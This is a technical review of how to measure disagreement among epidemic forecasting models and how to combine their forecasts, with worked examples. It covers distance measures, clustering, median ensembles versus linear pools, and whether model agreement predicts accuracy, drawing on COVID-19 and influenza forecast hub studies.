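Becker and colleagues built small ensembles from European forecasts and calculated the distance between the members of each one. They found no clear relationship between this distance and how well the ensemble performed. Their pool contained no near-identical or clearly poor models, so the result may not hold for pools with such models.

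### Shift and width

A distance reduces the difference between two forecasts to one number, and quite different disagreements can produce the same number. Compare a normal forecast with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 100 with each of these:

| Other forecast | Wasserstein distance | Cramér distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1,160, standard deviation 100 | 160 | 65 |
| Mean 1,000, standard deviation 300 | 160 | 27 |

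In the top row, one model predicts more deaths than the other, while in the bottom row both predict the same number but one forecast is much more uncertain. A health department would respond differently to these two cases. Resin and colleagues split each distance into shift, a difference in location, and dispersion, a difference in width. Each part has a direction, up or down for shift and wider or narrower for dispersion.

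Comparing central intervals splits the Wasserstein distance between two forecasts into shift and dispersion. For models A and B, the 50% intervals are 300 to 500 and 450 to 750. The lower ends are 150 apart and the upper ends 250 apart, a total of 400. B's interval is 100 longer than A's, so 100 of the 400 counts as dispersion. The remaining 300, twice the smaller gap, counts as shift. If one interval lay entirely inside the other, the whole difference would count as dispersion. Averaging shift and dispersion over every central interval from 0% to 100%, then halving them, gives the two parts of the Wasserstein distance. If both forecasts are normal distributions, about 141 of their distance of 200 is shift and 59 is dispersion.

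The Cramér distance needs a more complicated version that compares intervals of different coverage, but the idea is the same. Resin and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions, dispersion makes up a smaller share of the Cramér distance than of the Wasserstein distance. In the table above, for example, the Cramér distance for the difference in width is less than half that for the difference in means. Someone looking for overconfident models should therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance, or at least look at the dispersion part separately.

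Resin and colleagues give formulas for forecasts stored as quantiles, the Hub's format, but tried the method on climate models and economic surveys. They compared 29 climate models with records of summer temperature maxima in 136 grid cells across Europe. Most models were clearly shifted in one direction, and the models' distributions were consistently wider than the recorded ones. HadGEM2-ES had upward and downward shifts of similar size because the direction of its shift varied between cells. An epidemic model that predicts more deaths than other models in some states and fewer in others would produce the same pattern, and a comparison of national averages could miss it.

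### Grouping similar forecasts

A reader faced with 666 distances may want to know whether the models fall into a few groups. In *COVID-19 Ensemble Models Using Representative Clustering*, Kim, Kavak, Züfle, Anderson and colleagues propose a way to find such groups. They object to relying on a single average, citing an example in which three models each show that a river is unsafe to cross at some point, but the average of the three makes it look safe.

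The proposal treats each model's prediction as a "possible world", a term from research on uncertain databases, and has three stages after the choice of models:

1. Fill in missing predictions. Teams published on different days and looked different distances ahead, so a table of every model's forecast for every date has many gaps. Kim and colleagues planned to test several ways of filling them, from straight lines between known values to methods that also learn from the other models.
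2. Cluster the forecasts. Each one is a series of predicted cases, deaths or hospital admissions over time. An algorithm condenses each series into a few numbers and puts similar ones in the same group.
3. Choose a representative for each group: the forecast with the smallest total distance to the others. Report how far the furthest member is from it, called the radius, and what share of all forecasts the group contains.

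Suppose nine models predict 360, 390, 400, 430, 450, 700, 720, 770 and 9,000 deaths for the same week. The first five form a group with 400 as its representative and a radius of 50. The next three form another group, with 720 as its representative and the same radius. The model that predicts 9,000 is alone. Kim and colleagues would present a group's share of the predictions as a confidence level and its radius as an error bound, so the user would read that 56% of the predictions agree with 400 to within 50 deaths.

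This summary is easier to read than nine curves, and unlike the median it shows that there is a second group of models, but its radius and share can mislead. The radius measures how far apart the models in a group are, and it puts no limit on how far they are from the truth. The lone model has a radius of zero, which would make the most extreme forecast look the most precise. The share depends on how finely the algorithm divides the forecasts. If it split the largest group into 360, 390 and 400 and a separate group of 430 and 450, the largest group would have 33% of the models instead of 56%. Filling in missing values can also distort the result, because values inferred from other models tend to agree with them.

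#### Are all the models equally likely to be right?

The share of models in a group equals the probability that the group is right only if every model is equally likely to be right. Kim and colleagues stated this assumption and planned to replace it with weights learned from the models' accuracy.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* ranked the Hub's models on up to 17,006 predictions each, covering 79 weeks, 55 locations and four horizons. Every model scored best on some predictions, and all the models' ranks varied widely. Some, such as JHUAPL-BUCKY and PSI-DRAFT, often ranked in either the top or bottom quarter because they were overconfident, so they scored very well when they happened to be close and poorly otherwise.

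The assumption that the models are equally good is false as a description of them, even though different models were occasionally best. Only six of the 22 models in the retrospective assessment were statistically accurate. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, skill also varied widely among 24 teams that had made about 9.7 million state-level case forecasts.

Equal weighting is hard to improve on in practice. Becker and colleagues combined only the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. These combinations, with or without extra weight for the best models, were not consistently better than the median of all the models. Ray and colleagues also consider equal weighting a good choice, except when some forecasters have a stable record of doing well.

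That justifies giving models equal weight in a combined forecast, but it does not make a group's share of the models the probability that the group is right. Small changes in the weights can reverse the conclusion. If each of the three models in the middle group were twice as likely to be right as each of the others, that group would have a probability of 50% and the larger group 42%. The shares also add up to 100%, which leaves no probability that every group is wrong, as nearly every model was about German cases in early November 2020.

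#### What became of the proposal

Kim and colleagues described a plan and left implementing and testing it to future work, but the same group did try parts of it. In a summer project at George Mason University, *Ensemble Learning Interpretation of COVID-19 Simulation Models Through Clustering Latent Feature Representations*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied clustering to prominent models of COVID-19 deaths. To fill gaps, they found that straight lines between known values worked better than more complex methods, including tensor factorisation and generative adversarial networks. They attribute this to the complex methods not using the similarity between one day's value and the next. They then condensed the forecasts, grouped them around representatives and reported how far the other members of each group deviated from its representative.

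Yu and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict deaths from the other models' forecasts. Its average error in predicting a single day's deaths one week ahead was below 200, but this is not evidence that the clusters work. Testing the clusters would require checking whether those with 40% of the models contain the outcome about 40% of the time. No such test seems to have been published.

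### The measures compared

| Measure | What it uses | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The highest and lowest central predictions | Interval widths; everything between the extremes; grows with the number of models |
| Standard deviation | All central predictions | Interval widths; one outlier can dominate; larger in larger epidemics |
| Interquartile range | The middle half of the central predictions | Interval widths; models at the extremes |
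| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation and mean | Interval widths; unstable near zero |
| Standard deviation of logarithms | Logarithms of the central predictions | Interval widths; zeros need an adjustment |
| Variance decomposition | Each model's mean and variance | Shape of the distributions; overconfident models raise the between-model share |
| Wasserstein distance | All quantiles of two forecasts | Mixes shift and width unless split; larger in larger epidemics |
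| Cramér distance | All quantiles of two forecasts | As for Wasserstein, and gives less weight to width |
| Representative clustering | Whole forecast series, with gaps filled in | Unequal skill; the chance that all groups are wrong; depends on the number of groups |

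## What does a single combined forecast hide?

Measuring disagreement requires the separate forecasts, but many readers see only the combined one. Whether the combined forecast's interval widens when the models disagree depends on the method used to combine the forecasts. The US Hub's median ensemble can have the same interval whether its members agree closely or differ by hundreds of deaths.

### Averaging counts or averaging probabilities

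Quantile averaging takes one probability level at a time and averages the counts that the models give for it. If *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is model *i*'s quantile at level *p* and there are *N* models, the combined quantile is

*Q*(*p*) = (1/*N*) Σ *Q*ᵢ(*p*)

The median ensemble uses the same quantiles but takes their median at each level. A linear pool takes one count at a time and averages the probabilities. If *F*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that model *i* gives to a count of *x* or lower, then

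*F*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*x*)

The three normal forecasts of weekly deaths used earlier have means of 800, 1,000 and 1,200 and standard deviations of 100. Each model's 0.025 quantile is 196 below its mean, so the three quantiles are 604, 804 and 1,004, and their mean and median are both 804. The 0.975 quantiles are 996, 1,196 and 1,396, and their mean and median are both 1,196. Combining the forecasts by either the mean or the median of their quantiles therefore gives a 95% interval of 804 to 1,196, the same as the middle model's.

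The linear pool's 95% interval is 656 to 1,344 deaths. The chance of 656 or fewer deaths is about 7.5% under the model with the lowest forecast and almost zero under the other two. The average of the three probabilities is 2.5%, so 656 is the pool's 0.025 quantile. The upper end follows by symmetry.

| Means of the three models | Median ensemble, 95% interval | Linear pool, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
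| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 804 to 1,196 | 804 to 1,196 |
| 800, 1,000, 1,200 | 804 to 1,196 | 656 to 1,344 |
| 600, 1,000, 1,400 | 804 to 1,196 | 456 to 1,544 |

Someone who sees only the middle column can't tell whether the teams agreed. This matters most for rare outcomes. Suppose a health department will arrange extra mortuary space if it expects weekly deaths to pass 1,250. With the means in the second row, the chance of passing 1,250 is 0.6% under the median ensemble and about 10% under the linear pool.

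Both methods give a mean of 1,000. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that the pool is wider because it includes the models' disagreement about the mean, which is the between-model variance described in the previous section. Quantile averaging leaves that variance out. When the forecasts are normal, it gives another normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the members' means and standard deviations. The combined interval therefore widens if one team doubles its standard deviation, but only shifts if that team raises its whole forecast by 500 deaths.

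### What the median is good for

If the highest of the three forecasts were instead centred on 9,000 deaths, also with a standard deviation of 100, the quantile average would have a 95% interval of 3,404 to 3,796. All three models assign almost no probability to that range. The linear pool's interval would run from 656 to 9,144, which is too wide to be useful. The median ensemble's would still be 804 to 1,196.

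The US Hub received extreme forecasts like this often enough to settle the choice between mean and median. For the Hub's state forecasts, Ray and colleagues compared the plain mean and plain median of all members' quantiles with weighted versions of each. The weighted versions, which they call trained, used the ten models that had performed best recently, as the Hub's later death forecasts did. They experimented on forecasts made up to April 2021, then fixed the methods and scored them on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022.

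The plain median scored better than the plain mean in most comparisons, often by a large margin. In an ordinary week they scored about the same. The mean scored worse overall because it was occasionally far off, as in the Ohio death forecasts of February 2021. In the European Hub, its average score for deaths was about 666 deaths worse than the median's, which is comparable to being off by a further 666 deaths on every forecast.

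In the US, the trained weighted median beat the plain median on deaths in nearly every week, but on cases the average scores of the trained weighted mean and weighted median were about 2,005 and 2,387 worse than the plain median's. In Europe, both trained methods did worse than the plain median on cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues suspect that missing forecasts caused this, since about half the European models covered only a few countries and the ten best might include hardly any that covered a given country.

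Success in forecasting cases didn't last. In July 2021 a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one in the US Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. The trained combinations began to give it more weight just as the wave started to fade. The model kept predicting growth, and within weeks it had the worst score in the Hub. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-BUCKY in the Omicron wave. In January 2022 the Hub capped any one model's weight at 30%, after tests showed that a cap of 20 or 30% would have improved the case scores substantially.

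That episode also shows a weakness of the plain median. Ray and colleagues found that no more than two models accurately predicted the growth in cases at the start of new waves. About 30 models forecast cases in a typical week, and two high forecasts among 30 hardly move a median. The median therefore hid the only accurate forecasts when a warning would have been most useful.

A linear pool would have shown the few forecasts that were right about Omicron. If one model in 30 is far above the rest, it holds 3.3% of the pool's probability, so the pool's top 2.5% lies entirely inside that model's forecast. The upper end of the pool's 95% interval would then be that model's 25th percentile. But the pool would do the same for a model with a software error. Ray and colleagues considered removing outliers first, but forecasts that wrongly predicted growth look much like the few that were right about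 Omicron.

CDC still uses the plain median for influenza. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared it with trained combinations on three seasons of hospital admission forecasts. The table gives some of the national results as a ratio to the plain median's score, so a number below 1 means the trained method did better.

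| Season | Weighted median, 6 weeks of training | Weighted mean, 6 weeks | Weighted mean, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.97 | 3.59 | 2.32 |
| 2023–24 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2024–25 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

In each season, at least one trained method beat the plain median nationally, but none did so in all three. The weighted median with six weeks of training did better than the plain median in the first two seasons and worse in the third. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the plain median may be the better choice until one trained method consistently beats it. The plain median's national 95% intervals covered 81%, 91% and 92% of outcomes in the three seasons, so they were too narrow each time.

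Combining forecasts is widely accepted. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* reports that combined projections for England's Omicron waves were closer to the data than those of the individual models, though they did worst around peaks and troughs.

### Does disagreement belong in the interval?

Howerton and colleagues argue that the right way to combine forecasts depends on why the models disagree. Quantile averaging assumes that every forecast is an imperfect estimate of the same underlying distribution. If three teams estimate the infectious period from small samples of patients, their estimates will differ by chance, and averaging is the right way to reduce the noise. The linear pool assumes that each forecast describes a different future that could happen. If one team thinks immunity fades within months and another thinks it lasts, an average of their forecasts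 won't match what either team expects.

Forecasters can often choose between a linear pool and quantile averaging by checking past scores, as Ray and colleagues did. Howerton and colleagues mainly have in mind scenario projections, which seldom allow this because the assumptions behind them may never come true. If planners use the linear pool when the differences between models are only noise, they will overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and may take more drastic action than they need. If they average quantiles when the differences are real, they may be unprepared. Howerton and colleagues suggest working out the decision under several methods, since the choice of method matters less if the decision is the same.

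A linear pool also has a weakness in theory. Even when every forecast in it is well calibrated, the pool is too wide unless the forecasts are identical. Roughly speaking, if a model's 95% intervals cover 95% of outcomes, they are already wide enough to account for its errors, and pooling counts those errors again by adding the distance between models.

Most COVID-19 models, however, gave intervals that were too narrow, so the pool's extra width can be a useful correction. The median ensemble does not make this correction. Ray and colleagues found that the width of its 95% intervals tended to rank near the middle of its members' widths, so if the typical member is overconfident, the ensemble will be too.

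*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* uses real forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead in 2021 to compare the Hub's combined forecast with a linear pool that gave more weight to models with better-calibrated and narrower forecasts. Both performed well. The Hub's forecast was more informative, meaning more concentrated, while the pool was more statistically accurate across states. The pool's weights strongly favoured well-calibrated models, so its greater accuracy may not be due to pooling alone.

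A trimmed linear pool is a compromise between the full pool and the median ensemble. It drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each count and averages the rest. Suppose five normal forecasts have means of 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 and standard deviations of 100. The 95% interval is 678 to 1,322 for the full pool, 751 to 1,249 for the trimmed pool and 804 to 1,196 for the median ensemble. Trimming all but the middle probability at each count gives the median of the probabilities, which usually produces the same forecast as taking the median of the counts at each probability.

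### When the models form two groups

Suppose three of five models assume that restrictions will stay and predict about 200 deaths, while the other two assume they will end and predict about 1,000. The quantile average is centred on 520, which is unlikely under every model. The median ensemble stays close to 200 and hides the two forecasts that are five times as high. A change in one model can also shift the median sharply. If one of the three low forecasts arrives too late to be included, the median rises to about 600, and if that model instead assumes that restrictions will end, the median rises to about 1,000.

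Howerton and colleagues built a case like this by simulating an outbreak among 1,000 people with four versions of the SIR model, each with a different transmission rate. In two versions immunity was lasting, and in the other two it wore off after 26 weeks on average. They ran each version 100,000 times and counted the infections over a year.

The disease was likely either to die out after the first wave, with 500 to 1,000 infections, or to keep circulating as immunity wore off, with 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool had a peak in each range, but the quantile average had its second peak between them, at 1,000 to 1,500. Howerton and colleagues then generated 10,000 simulated outcomes, and the linear pool scored better than the quantile average on 84% of them.

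The same four models also predicted the worst single week. The biggest wave comes first, before fading immunity has much effect, so these predictions differed mainly because the models used different transmission rates. Here quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates. The best way to combine the same models can therefore depend on the quantity they predict. However, the simulated outcomes all came from the same kind of model as the predictions, so the experiment does not test what happens when every model is wrong in the same way.

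The river example that Kim and colleagues cite, from a 2007 work on climate mathematics by Mackenzie, illustrates the same problem with averages. In a version with invented depths, three models each predict the depth at the left, middle and right of a river that a walker can wade if it is never deeper than 1 metre. Each model predicts a channel 1.8 metres deep in one place and 0.3 metres of water in the other two, but they disagree about where the channel is. The average depth is 0.8 metres at every point, which looks safe although every model predicts a channel too deep to wade. The median is even more misleading, at 0.3 metres all the way across.

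A linear pool gives a one-in-three chance of deep water at each point, which is at least a warning, but it doesn't show that there is exactly one channel. Someone who treated the three points as independent would calculate about a 30% chance of crossing safely, although the chance is zero under all three models.

### What weekly summaries lose

If every model predicts one large peak but they disagree about the month, a forecast that combines them week by week may not show one. To avoid this, a forecasting hub can collect trajectories, which are simulated epidemics from the first week to the last, instead of quantiles for each week.

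Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, tested how much difference it makes to collect trajectories instead of quantiles. The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, a sister project of the forecast hub, collects scenario projections and made this switch in mid-2022. Its four scenarios for projections starting on 24 July 2022 combined two options for an autumn booster campaign (everyone over 18 or only people over 60) with two assumptions about vaccines (that they would work as well as they had against Delta, or as poorly as against the newer Omicron variants).

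Each team could submit up to 100 trajectories per scenario. Sherratt and colleagues analysed the five sets of projections with three models each: cases and deaths in Belgium and the Netherlands, and cases in Spain. These contained 5,920 trajectories, most a year long. The researchers then reduced the trajectories to the usual 23 quantiles per week and combined the three models in three ways: pooling all the trajectories, building a linear pool from the quantiles, and taking the median of the models' quantiles.

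All three combined projections had nearly the same central estimate but differed in the upper tail. For Spain, the upper end of the 98% interval averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people when computed from the trajectories and 173 when computed from the median of the quantiles. The median no longer showed a possible large autumn and winter wave in Spain, or the possibility of several peaks in Belgium.

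The loss came from taking the median, not from the quantile format. The linear pool used the same quantiles and was almost identical to the merged trajectories. With three models, the median at the 0.99 level is the middle model's value, so if only one model's forecast includes a huge wave, the combined forecast omits it.

Summarizing trajectories as weekly quantiles loses some information. Of the 5,920 trajectories, 10% had a larger total over the projection period than the country had recorded in the previous year. Weekly quantiles are not enough to calculate that share. A trajectory that is high in January may be low in June, so adding up the 0.9 quantiles of 52 weeks does not give the 0.9 quantile of the year. The number of waves and the height of the largest one can't be calculated from weekly quantiles either, and both were among the things the European Centre for Disease Prevention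 and Control had asked about.

Individual trajectories can also stay useful for longer, because they can be reweighted as new data arrive. Sherratt and colleagues compared each trajectory with the cases and deaths that countries later reported, and gave more weight to the closer ones, whatever scenario they came from. With only a few weeks of data, this did no better than equal weighting and sometimes did worse. With all 31 weeks, the typical score was 23% better, but the gain was uneven. Projections of Belgian deaths got worse with between 14 and 26 weeks of data.

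Quantiles still have advantages. The files are small, and some methods produce quantiles directly and have no trajectories to submit. A sample of 100 runs also gives little information about the tails, since a single run can decide a model's 0.99 quantile. Sherratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how many runs would be enough.

### Merging scenarios as well as models

A planner who receives four scenarios still has four combined projections to read. In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) merge these into one, which they call Ensemble², or "ensemble squared". Using data from ten rounds of the US Scenario Modeling Hub, they took the Hub's combined projection for each scenario, then the median of the four projections at each quantile level.

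One round covered the Omicron wave from 15 January to 2 April 2022. Its four scenarios combined two assumptions about how well the variant evaded immunity with two about how severe it was. Bay and colleagues always merged the scenarios with a median but tried three ways of merging the models, so their results also test those methods. The table shows rescaled weighted interval scores, where lower is better.

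| How the models were merged | Score | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ensemble | 0.55 | 36% | 74% |
| Trimmed linear pool | 0.53 | 60% | 94% |
| Full linear pool | 0.64 | 76% | 99% |
| Best single model | 0.69 | 43% | 86% |

The median ensemble and the trimmed pool have almost the same score, yet the median's 95% intervals missed 26% of outcomes and the trimmed pool's missed 6%. The score rewards narrow intervals enough to make up for many of the median's misses. A hospital that has to plan for the worst week might prefer the trimmed pool's wider intervals.

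Merging scenarios changes what the interval means. The 95% interval for a single scenario should contain the outcome if Omicron is as severe and evades as much immunity as that scenario assumes. The merged interval has no such condition, so it becomes a prediction of what will happen. Its reliability then depends on the choice of scenarios, and it weights all four equally, even though scenario projections don't include the probability that each scenario will occur.

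The median across scenarios also hides the extreme ones. With four values, the median is the midpoint of the middle two. If the 0.975 quantiles for weekly hospital admissions were 1,000, 1,400, 2,000 and 5,000, the median would be 1,700, and it would stay 1,700 even if the highest value were 50,000. Bay and colleagues argue that this is justified because the Hub designed its scenarios to lie on either side of what would really happen, so the truth should be somewhere between them. When scenarios are not designed for that purpose, they recommend averaging probabilities instead or leaving some scenarios out.

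The merged intervals mostly had good coverage over the ten rounds, especially with the trimmed pool. Bay and colleagues left out dates after a new variant had made a round's assumptions obsolete, which makes the coverage look somewhat better. The two rounds about the Delta variant still failed. Even the pessimistic scenarios predicted too few cases, hospital admissions and deaths, although the assumed range for how easily Delta spread seems to have been right. Vaccine protection may have faded faster than the models allowed, or people may have changed their behaviour.

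The merged projection's median score ranged from 2% better to 25% worse than the best of the four scenarios in each round. That is a decent result, since nobody knows beforehand which scenario will turn out best. But the merged projection suits only someone who wants to know how many beds to prepare. An official deciding whether to offer boosters to all adults or only to people over 60 needs separate scenarios, because merging them averages over the options the official is choosing between.

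## Is a forecast more reliable when the models agree?

A combined forecast may tend to have a smaller error when its member models agree closely. If so, a health department can judge a forecast on the day it comes out. Becker and colleagues found no clear link between agreement and performance, but they compared different ensembles, which doesn't show whether a single ensemble does better in weeks when its members agree.

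Even if an ensemble's spread perfectly matched the uncertainty in its forecasts, it would only partly predict the size of their errors. Suppose the spread is 50 deaths in half the weeks and 200 in the other half, and the errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation equal to the spread. When the spread is 50, the error is below 100 deaths 95% of the time. When the spread is 200, half the errors exceed 135 deaths, but one in five is still below 50 by chance. The correlation between the spread and the size of the error is 0.56. Under these assumptions it could never exceed about 0.8, however much the spread varied.

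### A rule from weather forecasting

Weather services commonly run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because they never know the current state of the atmosphere exactly. If the runs stay close together, that uncertainty has little effect on that day's forecast. Meteorologists call the link between the runs' disagreement and the quality of the forecast the spread-skill relationship.

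The relationship has an exact form when the members are interchangeable with the truth, meaning that nobody could pick out the real outcome from a shuffled list of the outcome and the runs. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, give the condition for an ensemble of *n* members:

average of (*x̄* − *y*)² = [(*n* + 1)/*n*] × average of *S*²

Here *x̄* is the members' mean, *y* is the outcome and *S*² is the members' variance, calculated by dividing by *n* − 1. The averages run over many forecasts. The factor (*n* + 1)/*n* appears because the outcome and the members all come from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance σ², the outcome contributes σ² to the expected squared error, and the mean of *n* members contributes σ²/*n*. With five members and a standard deviation of 100 deaths, the expected squared error is 12,000, so a typical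 error is about 110 deaths.

Up to means, variances and correlations, members are interchangeable with the truth if three things hold over the whole record:

- Their average equals the average outcome.
- They vary as much from one forecast date to another as the outcomes do.
- Two members are as closely correlated with each other as each of them is with the outcome.

The Forecast Hub's models may not meet these conditions, because a team's median is its best guess, not a random draw from the possible outcomes. Suppose ten teams all submitted the ideal forecast for a week, a normal distribution with a mean of 400 deaths and a standard deviation of 100. Their medians would all be 400 and the spread would be zero, but the combined forecast would typically miss by tens of deaths. The spread of the medians leaves out the variance within each model's forecast. Drawing an outcome at random from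 each team's distribution would add this variance, but only if the teams' intervals were wide enough, and most were not.

A team may also differ consistently from the others, for example by predicting too many deaths week after week. Teams that use the same counts and similar methods can make the same mistakes, and *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found highly correlated errors among the Hub's case models.

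There is therefore no reason to expect the equation to hold for the Hub. Errors might still be larger in weeks with more spread, even if the two numbers don't match. Epidemiologists have mostly tested this weaker claim.

### Influenza forecasts with a stated confidence

Epidemic forecasters used spread this way before COVID-19. *Week 51 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2012) predicted when influenza would peak in American cities and gave each forecast a confidence based on its spread. The ensemble members were runs of a single model, a version of SIR in which immunity wears off, so the method was close to the weather forecasters'.

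To turn spread into confidence, they made forecasts for 114 cities in past seasons, from 2003–04 to 2011–12, excluding the two pandemic seasons. They grouped these forecasts by how far ahead the predicted peak was and by how much the runs disagreed about its date. They then gave each new forecast a confidence equal to the share of past forecasts in its group that were correct, meaning within one week of the actual peak.

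They did this separately with past forecasts for the city, its region and the whole country, and published the resulting range. On 28 December 2012 the confidence was 80–99% for Atlanta, 20–60% for Seattle and 20–99% for New York City. New York's range is too wide to be very informative. Once the logarithm of the variance fell below about 2.5 to 3, forecasts with less spread were no longer more accurate.

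Atlanta shows how high confidence could mislead. For four weeks, forecasts had put the city's influenza peak in week 49, with at least 80% confidence each time. By the end of December, recorded activity was higher for week 51 than for week 49, so those forecasts would be wrong unless later revisions changed the record. Revisions had already done so for other weeks in Atlanta. A week earlier, recorded activity had been higher for week 49 than for week 50, and then new reports reversed the order.

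Over the whole winter, the confidence based on past forecasts for all cities together matched accuracy reasonably well, but the confidence based on a single city's past forecasts often did not. Chicago's past forecasts had shown a strong link between spread and accuracy, yet the 2012–13 forecasts never predicted the city's peak well.

The link between agreement and accuracy also varies by climate. *Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries* used 300 runs per forecast. In temperate regions, forecasts of the peak's date became slightly less accurate as the spread among the runs grew. In the tropics, the spread did not clearly indicate how accurate the forecast date was, but it did indicate how accurate the forecast height of the peak was.

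### Rival models on simulated outbreaks

The influenza forecasts all came from one model. Béchade and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 14 different models on their 324 simulated outbreaks, generated with a program that simulates individuals in a population of one million. They halved, doubled or left unchanged each of four characteristics of the disease, such as the share of symptomatic cases that become severe, which gives 81 combinations. They ran each combination with four patterns of movement: Swedish mobility data from the pandemic, a seasonal cycle, abrupt lockdowns and no change.

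Every 20 days the models forecast the number of patients in hospital 7 and 14 days later. Béchade and colleagues measured the spread as the coefficient of variation of the 14 predictions, and the error as the percentage difference between the median ensemble's forecast and the actual number. They left out dates with fewer than 10 patients.

The error was small when the coefficient of variation was small. A large coefficient of variation came with a larger error on average, but individual errors ranged widely, as in the invented example above, where a wide spread allows large errors without guaranteeing them. For 7-day forecasts, the correlation between the coefficient of variation and the error was 0.51, so the spread accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the error. The highest correlation expected for an unbiased ensemble was about 0.6.

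This is the clearest evidence that agreement between rival models goes with accuracy, but it has several weaknesses:

- The simulated data arrived daily without delays or reporting errors, and every outbreak began with nobody immune.
- Both measures are relative to the size of the epidemic. Both tend to be large when few people are in hospital, so some of the correlation may come from small numbers.
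- When a model's calculation failed, Béchade and colleagues substituted the average of the past seven days. If several models failed on the same date, they agreed perfectly for a reason that had nothing to do with the outbreak.

They also ran the models on real hospital data from Sweden, France, the Czech Republic, Belgium and the United States in 2020. The median ensemble missed by 14% on average at 7 days, compared with 26% for the seven-day average. At 14 days it missed by 27%, compared with 38%. They did not report whether the spread predicted the error in these countries, and they want further validation before anyone uses it to assign confidence to real forecasts.

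### Agreement about the shape of the curve

Models that disagree about numbers may still agree about direction. In *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts*, Srivastava, Singh and Lee (2022) give the example of a CDC notice from October 2021. It predicted 210,000 to 870,000 new cases for a week at the end of the month, but the models agreed on the trend. They measured this kind of agreement in the Hub's state and national forecasts of cases and deaths.

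They compared each model's forecasts for the next four weeks with six basic shapes, which they call shapelets. One is a flat line, and the others are:

| Shape | Values over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Surge | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Steady increase | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Near the peak | −1, −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 |
| Past the peak | −1, −2, −4, −8 |
| Steady decrease | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The correlation between a forecast and each of these five shapes shows how similar they are, whatever the scale. But correlation treats a steady rise from 400 to 403 deaths like a steady rise from 400 to 700, so the method also needs a measure of flatness:

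φ = 0.1^(*m*/θ)

Here *m* is the average weekly change in the forecast, ignoring its sign, and θ is the steepest average change over four weeks recorded in that place by 28 June 2020. A flat forecast has φ = 1, and a forecast with *m* = θ has φ = 0.1. Srivastava and colleagues multiply the five correlations by 1 − φ and append a sixth number, 2φ − 1, for similarity to the flat line.

Each forecast is now a list of six numbers. The similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity, Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² √Σ*b*ᵢ²). It runs from −1 for opposite lists to 1 for lists in the same proportions. The agreement score for a week is the average of this similarity over all pairs of models.

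Suppose θ is 100 and three models predict these deaths:

| Model | Predicted deaths | Similarity to model A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400, 500, 600, 700 | 1 |
| B | 800, 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 | 0.999 |
| C | 700, 600, 500, 400 | −0.72 |

Models A and B forecast curves of almost the same shape, although B predicts twice as many deaths as A every week. The similarity between B and C is −0.69, so the agreement score for the three models is −0.13.

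Srivastava and colleagues used the same similarity measure to score the Hub's combined forecast and a "shape average" (the average of the members' six-number lists) against the recorded curve. They also separated the weeks when the real trend continued from those when it changed.

| | Cases, trend continued | Cases, trend changed | Deaths, trend continued | Deaths, trend changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
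| Shape average | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Hub's combined forecast | 0.45 | −0.025 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

When the trend in cases changed, the shape of the Hub's combined forecast was on average unrelated to what happened. The shape average did much better, so some members must have predicted the change. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow cases by some weeks, so models can use a change in cases to predict one in deaths.

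Forecasts tended to score higher when the models agreed more, for both cases and deaths, and this link was stronger for the shape average than for the Hub's combined forecast. For cases, the agreement score was above 0.25 in about 60% of state-week combinations. Among those, the shape average scored no lower than about 0.25, but the Hub's combined forecast, which CDC published, scored as low as about −1, meaning it predicted the opposite of the real shape.

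Raising the threshold for agreement can only remove forecasts, so the worst score cannot fall, even if agreement is unrelated to accuracy. But a random 60% of the forecasts would usually still include some of the worst, so a minimum as high as 0.25 is real evidence that agreement is related to accuracy. It is still unclear how much credit the models deserve. In the California death forecasts that Srivastava and colleagues plot, agreement fell when the trend was shifting. A forecast that continued the recent trend would also have done well in the weeks of high agreement and badly in the rest, but they did not score such a forecast.

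### Overconfident case forecasts

Nearly all the models can agree and still miss a coming change. Johansson and colleagues examined this kind of failure in state case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021. They used the estimated reproduction number to label each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir (the low point between waves).

| Phase | Coverage of 95% intervals | Common mistake |
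|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Below 50% as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew | Too few cases |
| Peak | Below 95% for most teams | Predicting further growth |
| Decreasing | Below 95% for most teams | Too many cases |
| Nadir | The highest of the four for nearly all teams | Predicting further decline |

In November 2020, even the Hub's combined one-week-ahead forecast had coverage below 50% across the states and territories. For the last case forecasts that CDC posted, in December 2021, the counts fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon.

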